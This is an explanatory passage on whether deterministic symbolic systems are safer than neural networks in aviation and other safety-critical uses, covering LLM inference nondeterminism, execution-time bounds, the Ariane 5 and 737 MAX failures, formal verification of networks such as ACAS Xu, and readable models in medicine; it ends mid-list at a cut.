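Chatbots often answer the same question differently, and much of this variation is deliberate. The neural network behind a chatbot, called a language model, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program around it usually draws one at random. Developers can turn this sampling off by setting a number called the temperature to zero. The program then always takes the most probable token, but the answers can still vary.

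The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a network in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three, and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4   →   1000 + 4   →   1000
1000 + (4 + 4)   →   1000 + 8   →   1010
```

In the first line, 1004 rounds to 1000, so the computer loses each 4. In the second, the two 4s are added first to make 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still affect the last ones. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a difference that small can change which one ranks first. All the later text builds on that token. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is especially strong in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where it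 can change the accuracy of the final answers.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that parallel hardware is an incomplete explanation for changes in the order of addition. Engineers had often blamed it because a graphics processor shares a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which cores finish first. However, multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave results that matched to the last bit. Language models also do not normally use addition whose order depends on core speed when they generate text.

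The main cause was the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides each sum. When there are few requests, the program may split one sum between several cores so that fewer sit idle. In the example, one core might hold 1000 while another adds 4 and 4, giving 1010. When the batch is full, a single core might do the whole sum from left to right and get 1000. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would give the same results, but a user controls only one of those requests.

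Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large language model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the temperature at zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City", which is also correct. When the engineers replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

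The repeatable software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is still about 62 per cent longer than with the ordinary software.

Other developers quickly reduced this cost:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent later that month. The software also lets a user fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, so that even sampled answers repeat. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.
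- *LLM-42* (2026) found a problem on shared servers. When one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56 per cent. The paper proposes a cheaper method.
- In *EigenAI* (2026), the developers say their repeatable matrix multiplication runs at 95 to 98 per cent of the speed of the standard library.

Fixing the batch problem did not remove every source of variation. In *Vosti* (September 2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two widely used programs for running language models. They changed the batch, the way the program split a long prompt, and whether it reused earlier work. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical results throughout, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four gave mismatches in every kind of test. The tests compared the models' raw scores for each token,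 so the text may often have been the same. Qin and colleagues then built their own program, Vosti, and proved that such changes cannot alter its scores if the compiler and hardware behave as the proof assumes. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than the ordinary modes.

The Vosti guarantee applies to one fixed combination of model, software and hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get identical results on different graphics processors by making the order of addition depend only on the size of the problem.

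A runway detector in an aircraft has no other users. Its developers can make it process one image at a time, fix the order of every addition and certify that exact program, so they can avoid this variation in flight. A new processor or compiler could still change the rounding, which is one reason to test the network again on the aircraft's own computer.

### How long an answer takes

On running time, an ordinary neural network has an advantage over some symbolic systems. In a feed-forward network, data pass through each layer once and never loop back. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units does a million multiplications whether the camera sees a runway or thick fog. (A chatbot is different, because it runs the network once per token and the length of its answer varies.)

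Logical search can take far longer on one problem than on another of the same size. A typical task is to set each variable to yes or no so that every rule holds. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Good solvers skip most of them, but hard problems can still take exponentially long. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) compared a neural network with the solver CaDiCaL on the same random problems. The network's running time grew linearly with the number of variables, while CaDiCaL's grew exponentially.

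The network in that study suggested which variables the solver should try first, and this saved time overall on problems with more than roughly 150 variables. The solver still had to do the search because only it could guarantee the answer. Many symbolic systems, including the five-line alarm and the stopping-distance monitor, do no search and run as predictably as a network does.

A fixed amount of work does not always take a fixed amount of time. Fetching a number from a processor's cache, a small and fast memory, takes much less time than fetching it from main memory. *MultiVic* (2025) points out that graphics processors are fast but their timing is hard to predict, partly because their cores compete for shared memory. The time taken by a single step inside a unit can also vary. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes standard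 versions of some non-linear steps whose running time depends on the input, and replaces them with versions that always take the same time.

Engineers of real-time systems calculate a worst-case execution time, a limit that the program will never exceed on a given processor. A tool calculates this limit from the compiled code and a model of the hardware. Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues did this in *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device* for a network of about 3 million weights that removes background noise for headsets and hearing aids. They ran it on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing. The calculated limit was 64.4 million cycles, or about 0.8 seconds, and the measured time was 28.6 million cycles, or 0.36 seconds. Part of the gap probably comes from the data cache, because the tool could not guarantee that the data for even one read would be there.

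Cerioli and colleagues had also replaced floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which made the network more than 400 times faster on Patmos. Adding whole numbers also gives the same total in any order, as long as the computer has room to store it.

*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for aircraft systems, built by researchers in Toulouse, that turns a trained feed-forward network into C code whose worst-case running time can be calculated. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that divides the work among several cores. For an image-recognition network, the calculated worst-case time fell by only 8 per cent, from 29.0 billion cycles on one core to 26.8 billion on four, because two early layers account for most of the work and, as the network stood, each had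 to run on a single core.

At a billion cycles a second, the upper limit on that network's running time on four cores would be nearly 27 seconds, far too long for a landing. The calculation also uses a safety margin for delays when cores compete for memory, instead of analysing them. So engineers can now bound the running time of a small or medium-sized network on a simple processor, but they may have to give up speed or use a smaller network.

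### Deterministic and statistical at the same time

An AI system can be both deterministic and statistical, although vendors often contrast the two. Suppose a program learns the cargo-hold alarm's temperature limit from past cases by taking the midpoint between the hottest hold without a fire and the coolest hold with one. One airline's records give 70 and 86 degrees, so its limit is 78. Another airline's records give 74 and 90, so its limit is 82. With little smoke in the hold, the first alarm sounds at 79 degrees, when the specification requires it to stay silent, and the second stays silent at 81, when it should sound.

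Each alarm has a one-line rule that gives the same answer every time. But the limit came from a sample, and a different sample would have produced a different limit. To find out how often the rule is wrong, the airline has to test it on new cases, as it would with a neural network. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality applies to both because it depends on the number of test cases, not on the model's internals.

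Literal Labs accepts much of this. Its Logic-Based Networks learn logical relationships from data, and the company warns that a deterministic model trained on poor data will keep giving the same wrong output.

In its vendor description on Slashdot, Intelligent Artifacts contrasts its technology, GAIuS, with AI "designed using a mathematical and statistical lens" and says that GAIuS comes from information theory instead. Information theory is largely a theory of probabilities, so this origin does not show whether GAIuS relies on statistics. If GAIuS predicts from past records, its accuracy on new cases can only be estimated. It would avoid this limitation only where people supply all the rules and can check them against a specification.

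According to the same description, the system can learn in real time. Determinism then guarantees less, because learning changes the internal state on which the output depends. For example, suppose the alarm that copies the label of the closest past record sounds on Monday at 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke, because the closest record is a fire. The crew finds no fire, and the alarm stores the case with the label "no fire". On Tuesday, the alarm stays silent at the same reading, even though the program has followed its rules exactly both times.

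An aircraft that had not stored Monday's case would still sound the alarm, so tests on one aircraft would no longer show how the other behaves. To reproduce an error, investigators would need a copy of the alarm's records from that moment as well as the sensor readings. Regulators and researchers have mostly avoided this problem by starting with systems that stop learning before they enter service. NASA, for instance, focused on such networks when it collected the kinds of evidence that certification might require. A vendor could also switch off learning before delivery, but could then no longer advertise real-time learning.

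### Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX

Two well-known failures involved deterministic software without machine learning. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The unit that measured its motion used software from Ariane 4. One step converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be higher than 32,767. The value had stayed below this limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the value exceeded the limit. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required.

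The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The failed calculation was not needed after lift-off. According to the official inquiry, the unit's requirements had not included Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody had tested the unit with that trajectory.

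In the second case, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. To make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, Boeing had given it a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed.

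MCAS responded to the false readings as Boeing had designed it to. In its safety assessment, Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. The mistakes were in the design and its assumptions, and running the program again with the same readings would have given the same commands.

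Advocates of determinism reply that engineers can find and repair a repeatable fault. Literal Labs argues that engineers can reproduce the failure, examine the input, trace the decision and correct the logic, whereas an intermittent error may delay the investigation. Both cases support this. After the Ariane accident, investigators reproduced the failure by feeding the recorded flight data into a simulation. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-nose event and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

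This is a good argument against systems whose output varies for no known reason, but it does not favor symbolic systems over neural networks with fixed weights. If a runway detector makes a mistake and the aircraft has recorded the image, engineers can reproduce the mistake. Fixing it will be harder than fixing a program that people can read. The Ariane investigators could point to one conversion in the code, and the MCAS engineers could add a comparison between two sensors, because both programs were readable.

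Someone must also find a fault, in a test or an accident, before engineers can reproduce it, and the repair then takes time. Boeing was still working on its changes to MCAS when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, less than five months after the Lion Air flight.

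## Whether neural networks can be formally verified

Proving what a program will do for every input in a stated range sometimes lets engineers find a fault before a test or accident reveals it. Since 2017, researchers have proved properties of neural networks with hundreds of units, and more recently of networks with over a hundred million weights. These results contradict Boiten's assumption, in arguing against neural networks, that engineers can only test them. Computing time still limits what researchers can prove, but for networks that process camera images, the bigger difficulty is often writing down what to prove.

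### The question and a worked example

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a forbidden output. The task is to prove that no input in the set produces the forbidden output, or else to find one that does. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, gives the requirement as a formula, which in words is:

```
for every input x:
    if x is in the stated set, then network(x) is acceptable
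```

The toy fire alarm adds the degrees above 70 to the percentage points of smoke above 40 and sounds if the total is more than 10. Each of its two units is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns a negative result into zero.

Suppose the set contains all readings up to 75 degrees and 45 per cent smoke, and the forbidden output is an alarm. Each unit then gives a number between 0 and 5, so the sum is at most 10 and the alarm stays silent. This calculation covers every reading in the set, including fractional values that no tester would try. The method is called interval bounds because it calculates the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs.

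If the set extends to 80 degrees and 50 per cent smoke, each unit can reach 10 and the sum can reach 20. The proof fails, and here the network does break its specification, for instance at 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke.

Interval bounds can also fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Another network with two ReLU units limits how sharply an autopilot turns. It receives a requested turn, x, between 0 and 30 degrees, and must never order a turn of more than 25 degrees.

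```
A = the larger of x and 0
B = the larger of x − 20 and 0
turn = A − B
```

A ranges from 0 to 30 and B from 0 to 10, so interval bounds allow a turn of 30 − 0 = 30 degrees. But A is 30 only when x is 30, and then B is 10. The calculation doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. Since x is never negative, A always equals x, and only B needs two cases:

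- If x is 20 or less, B is 0. The turn equals x, so it is at most 20.
- If x is more than 20, B is x − 20. The turn is x − (x − 20), which is exactly 20.

The network's command therefore never exceeds 20 degrees. Within each case, the network is a linear formula, and computers can quickly solve problems with thousands of linear formulas.

### Why some networks are hard to verify

Neural networks are hard to verify formally because there are so many cases to check. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number.

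A better method might avoid most of them, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would also solve all the others quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

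Checking a proposed violation is easy, because engineers only have to run the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues turned a well-known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle has a list of yes-or-no variables and a list of demands. Each demand offers three options, such as "a is yes, or b is yes, or c is no", and at least one must hold. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single ReLU unit can test this demand:

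```
result = 1 − (the larger of 0 and 1 − a − b − (1 − c))
```

The result is 1 if at least one option holds and 0 if none does. For a puzzle with 50 demands, the network has 50 such units and adds up their results. The total can reach 50 only if some set of answers meets every demand, so a verifier that could always tell whether it reaches 50 could solve any 3-SAT puzzle. (The inputs to a network can also be fractions, and Katz and colleagues added further units to keep them close to 0 or 1.)

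This result concerns the worst case. Many networks that engineers want to verify are much easier to check, just as a Sudoku solver finishes most puzzles quickly.

### How the tools became faster

Reluplex, a tool built by Katz and colleagues, puts off splitting units into on and off cases for as long as it can. It first looks for values that fit all the linear formulas, ignoring the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. It then repairs the units that break this rule, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds it had calculated often determined whether each of the others was on or off. Reluplex handled 300 units, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20, in a single hidden layer.

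Most of the leading tools now use bound propagation, which bounds each unit above and below with a straight-line formula instead of just a range. In the autopilot, B is always at least x − 20, whether it is on or off. The turn is x − B, so it can't be more than x − (x − 20) = 20, which proves the property without any splitting.

The choice of line affects how tight the bound is. B is also always at least 0, but using that line shows only that the turn is at most x, which still allows a turn of 30. α,β-CROWN, a tool developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, adjusts its lines automatically to get tighter bounds.

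If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into parts, either by treating a unit's on and off states separately or by dividing the input range, and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops the parts it can prove safe and keeps splitting the rest. This method is called branch-and-bound, and graphics processors speed it up because they can work on many parts at once.

A failed proof can still be informative. Kwiatkowska describes methods that calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs on which a network behaves acceptably. For the fire alarm, false alarms make up 1.25 per cent of the input range if we count all temperatures from 0 to 80 degrees and all smoke readings from 0 to 50 per cent equally. Cargo holds are usually cool and free of smoke, so a crew would not hear false alarms at this rate.

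### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 24 main sets. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a violation in 1,182. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

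| What the networks do | Weights in each | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid others (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000–262,000 | Predictions stay in range and change as expected | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify small photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
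| Classify small photos (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | The same, with some larger changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify large photos (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem for the network with 138 million weights, but left 77 of 200 unsettled for the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU, and the size of the permitted change also affects difficulty.

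These shares do not indicate how often a proof would succeed on an engineer's own network. The organisers want problems that separate good tools from bad ones, so the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones. The traffic-sign results are still discouraging, because no tool proved the property for any image.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network, but accepting a proof usually means trusting the tool. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other reported more than 123. ACT may use a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the people who proposed the vision-transformer problems warn that this set may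 not expose faulty tools.

The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean does in mathematics. Such proofs would also help with verifiers written by AI. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. It came second, settling 3,108 problems without a wrong answer.

### Collision avoidance with a table and with networks

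ACAS Xu allows an unusually direct comparison between a table and neural networks, because engineers have built it both ways. The system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. It can report "clear of conflict" or advise a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

The table came first, and its designers built it using dynamic programming, which scores each possible action by working out where it may lead. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table covering 120 million situations, each defined by seven quantities such as the distance to the intruder and the speed of each aircraft. The table stores a score for each of the five pieces of advice in every situation, or 600 million numbers in total.

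These numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers shrank the table by a factor of 180. Existing certified aircraft computers can't hold that much, but about 120 megabytes would fit. Newer hardware could store the whole table, but certifying it is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues first tried to compress the table into decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether the intruder is closer than a certain distance. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6 per cent of situations. A neural network of 2.4 megabytes differed in only 2 per cent. Running it took 50 times as long as looking up the answer in the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks. Each covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, and only one has to run at a time.

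They then compared the final networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters.

| | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Over 2 GB | Under 3 MB |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Chance of reversing the direction of a turn | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Time to give advice, relative to the table | 1 | 0.97 |

The difference in near-collisions is about 21 in 10 million encounters and could be due to chance. An earlier version of the 45 networks was clearly worse than the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, until Julian and colleagues changed how they trained it. Simulation also leaves untested situations between the ones it covers, and a network could give bad advice in one of them.

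Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to look for such gaps. They wrote ten properties, some for most or all of the networks and others for just one. The table shows seven of the ten.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays on the right side of a limit | Proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
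| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst-scoring advice | Violated by 35 networks; proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on 1 network | – |
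| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three properties for one network each, in between 6 and 50 hours.

The 35 violations came from a mistake in the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may score "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

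In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, proving the first property took an average of more than two and a half hours per network. In the 2026 results, PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems, which appear to be that same property on each of the 45 networks. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

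The competition also included 50 new problems called "monotonic" ACAS Xu, and four tools found a violation in every one. The organisers had not yet published a description of the properties being tested, so it is unclear whether the violations would matter in flight.

Airbus and its partners have designed a hybrid version that does not need every proof to succeed. It uses the networks where engineers can prove that they match the table, and the table elsewhere. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* presents this design as a way to compress the table while keeping the system safe. Pagetti (2023), one of the designers, describes the fallback as a safety net for places where the networks do not copy the table well.

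A failed proof then increases memory use instead of reducing safety. At four bytes per number, the 120 megabytes available would hold the networks and about 5 per cent of the table, so the hybrid fits only if proofs succeed almost everywhere.

The table also gives engineers a known right answer for each input, which they rarely have for a neural network. Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the simplest situation for this reason. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses the same case to work out how developers could argue that such a system meets the upcoming aviation standard for machine learning. But aircraft could still collide even if the network matches the table, since the table itself allowed near-collisions in the simulations.

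### Nobody can write a formula for a pedestrian

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can express "the intruder is straight ahead" in numbers. But they cannot write a formula over pixels that defines when an image contains a pedestrian or a runway.

Galois, an American formal methods company, makes the same point about stop signs. It asks how anyone could define the relationship between pixel values that makes an image show a stop sign rather than a tree. If engineers had such a formula, they could put it in the car and wouldn't need the network.

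Most proofs about vision therefore concern a narrower property called local robustness. Researchers take a photo that the network labels correctly, allow every pixel to change slightly, and try to prove that the label stays the same. A small colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits. A proof covers all these images, which testing could never do, but they all look the same to a person.

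Kwiatkowska shows a network that classified a red traffic light as green after one pixel changed. A local robustness proof would rule out this error for that photo, but it would not cover other photos. If a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by far more than the proof allows. And if the network misses the pedestrian in the original photo, a proof that its output is stable only shows that it will also miss them in every variation covered.

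Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. In an example from Ladner and colleagues, a network trained to withstand changes of two steps per colour value classified 83.5 per cent of the test photos correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 per cent. With changes of eight steps, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 95 per cent of the same photos correctly.

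Some researchers describe the changes in physical terms instead of pixels. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involved small movements and rotations of a robot's camera. The best tools proved that the network kept the same label in 93 of 100 cases and found violations in six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot moves much further between images.

Another approach adds a second network that generates the images. In one set of test cases, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of the scene. Another network then estimates the distance from that image. Engineers can now specify that the estimate must be close to the distance given to the generator, which is close to the guarantee that the stopping-distance monitor needs for a lorry. The best tools proved this property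 in eight of 21 cases and found violations in 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include everything a real camera might capture.

A symbolic system connected to the same camera has the same problem. Suppose its rules identify a pedestrian by an upright shape with a head and two moving legs. Engineers could prove that the program follows these rules exactly, but it would still miss a person in a wheelchair. Reading the rules may help someone notice this, which is an advantage over a network, but it does not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian. The evidence that either system recognises pedestrians therefore has to come largely from data and testing.

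### Proofs about symbolic systems

Symbolic systems have a much longer record of successful proofs than neural networks, and some of the best examples come from railways. The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, refining a mathematical specification in stages until it became code and proving at each stage that the new version agreed with the last. They produced about 86,000 lines of code this way and reported finding no errors in the tests that followed the proofs.

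Railways also use formal proofs for interlocking, the logic that prevents signals and points from sending trains into each other's path. In a simple case, two routes cross, and their signals must never both be green. A large station has too many possible states to check one by one, so engineers can instead prove that the rule holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. The rule then holds as long as the system follows its program and the equipment works.

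According to Logical Hacking, a research website on software verification, neural networks fit badly into this tradition because their learned behaviour is not written as readable code. The formal techniques required by standards such as EN 50128, for railway software, usually rely on such code. The site's researchers are trying to solve this problem by verifying networks in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

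But the railway proofs also succeed because the problem is easy to specify. Equipment on the track detects whether a train occupies a section, so the software receives a clear yes or no. Engineers know the track layout and can list the dangerous combinations of routes. If the railway adds a camera system to detect people on a level crossing, a proof about the interlocking cannot show that the system will recognise them.

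Symbolic systems are not always easier to verify either, even once the property is written down. Many practical systems are tree ensembles, which add up the scores of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is readable, but 3-SAT can be encoded in an ensemble as easily as in a neural network. For the demand "a is yes, or b is yes, or c is no", one small tree checks a, then b, then c, and scores 1 as soon as an option holds or 0 if none does. With 50 demands and one tree for each, determining whether the total can reach 50 is again the same as solving the puzzle.

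A large rule base has the same difficulty if its rules can combine conditions freely with "and", "or" and "not". The table compares the worst cases for several kinds of system.

| System | How to look for a forbidden output | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | Check each end point that gives the output | Fast |
| An alarm that copies the closest past record | For each record with that label, check whether any input in the set is closest to it | Fast |
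| A tree ensemble | Search combinations of end points | NP-complete |
| Rules with "and", "or" and "not" | Search combinations of conditions | NP-complete |
| A ReLU network | Search combinations of units that are on or off | NP-complete |
| A program with unlimited loops and memory | No method works for every program | Undecidable |

In the second row, systems that learn readable records have the advantage. If closeness means ordinary straight-line distance, the inputs closer to a given record than to any other form a region with flat sides, and a computer can quickly check whether any of them lie in the stated set. If GAIuS works similarly, its maker may be able to prove properties of it more easily than a rival could prove them of a neural network, but the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

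Engineers who write symbolic software can also avoid the worst case by designing the software from the start to be easy to verify, and can rewrite a part if its proof becomes too difficult. Engineers who retrain a neural network usually have to verify all of it again. For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, that may now take only seconds per property.

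## Whether readable models give people usable explanations

A proof establishes what a system will never do, but after an accident or a surprising output, people also want to know why the system acted as it did. Advocates of replacing neural networks promise that readable models will let people find out. Sometimes they have, but in other cases people had the whole formula in front of them and still overlooked a large error.

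### The argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched a model on every input, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.

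The toy fire alarm shows how this happens. Suppose an engineer explains the network using the rule in the specification, that the alarm sounds if the temperature is above 80 degrees or smoke is above 50 per cent. This is right for almost every reading, but at 76 degrees and 46 per cent smoke the network sounds the alarm when the rule says it should be silent. The engineer could add that exception, then another at 77 and 44, and so on. An explanation that covered every exception would be equivalent to the network's own rule, that the alarm sounds if the degrees above 70 plus the percentage points of smoke above 40 come to more than 10.

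People can read the toy network, so an exact explanation of it is useful. An exact explanation of a network with millions of weights is as unreadable as the weights, and a shorter one is wrong for some inputs, often the unusual ones that people most want explained. Rudin points out that if an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell when. She wants developers to build a readable model from the start, and thinks they would rarely lose accuracy by doing so.

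Post-hoc methods can also produce explanations when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks, whose weights are random. If a method explains an untrained network just as convincingly as a trained one, its explanation is weak evidence of how the trained network works.

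Rudin's argument is still compatible with explanations that cover only part of a network's behaviour but are exactly right about that part. For example, the statement "The alarm stays silent whenever the temperature is at most 75 and the smoke at most 45" is simpler than the toy network, and interval bounds prove that it is true. Such statements are hard to find and prove for a large network.

The argument also applies beyond neural networks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. One example is a private company's air-quality model, which Google used in place of the official index during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin says it rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. By this definition, GAIuS is a black box to anyone Intelligent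 Artifacts has not shown how it works, no matter how readable its records are.

### What doctors found in a pneumonia model

The best support for Rudin's position is a study of pneumonia patients. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

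The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

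Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using the records of 14,199 patients. Their model adds up scores for individual features and some pairs of features. Each score depends on only one or two features, so the developers can draw it as a graph, and doctors can examine the graphs one at a time. The asthma graph showed the lower risk. Doctors who know the reason can set that score to zero or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, because the model might pick up the same pattern from a related feature such as wheezing.

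Accuracy tests alone could miss this problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model could predict their outcomes accurately and still be dangerous to use when deciding who should go home.

But the readable model had learned the dangerous pattern too. Its graph showed that asthma lowered the score, but readers needed medical knowledge to see that this was a problem and why. If the pattern had involved a blood test that doctors had no strong expectations about, they might have overlooked it.

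### Flat prices and overlooked errors

Caruana and colleagues were experts who examined a model before anyone used it. A doctor or pilot who receives a model's output has much less time. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments on what people in roughly that position do with a readable model. The experiments had 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 participants, all recruited online.

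The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model, which was a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. The researchers varied two things, at random:

- Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight.
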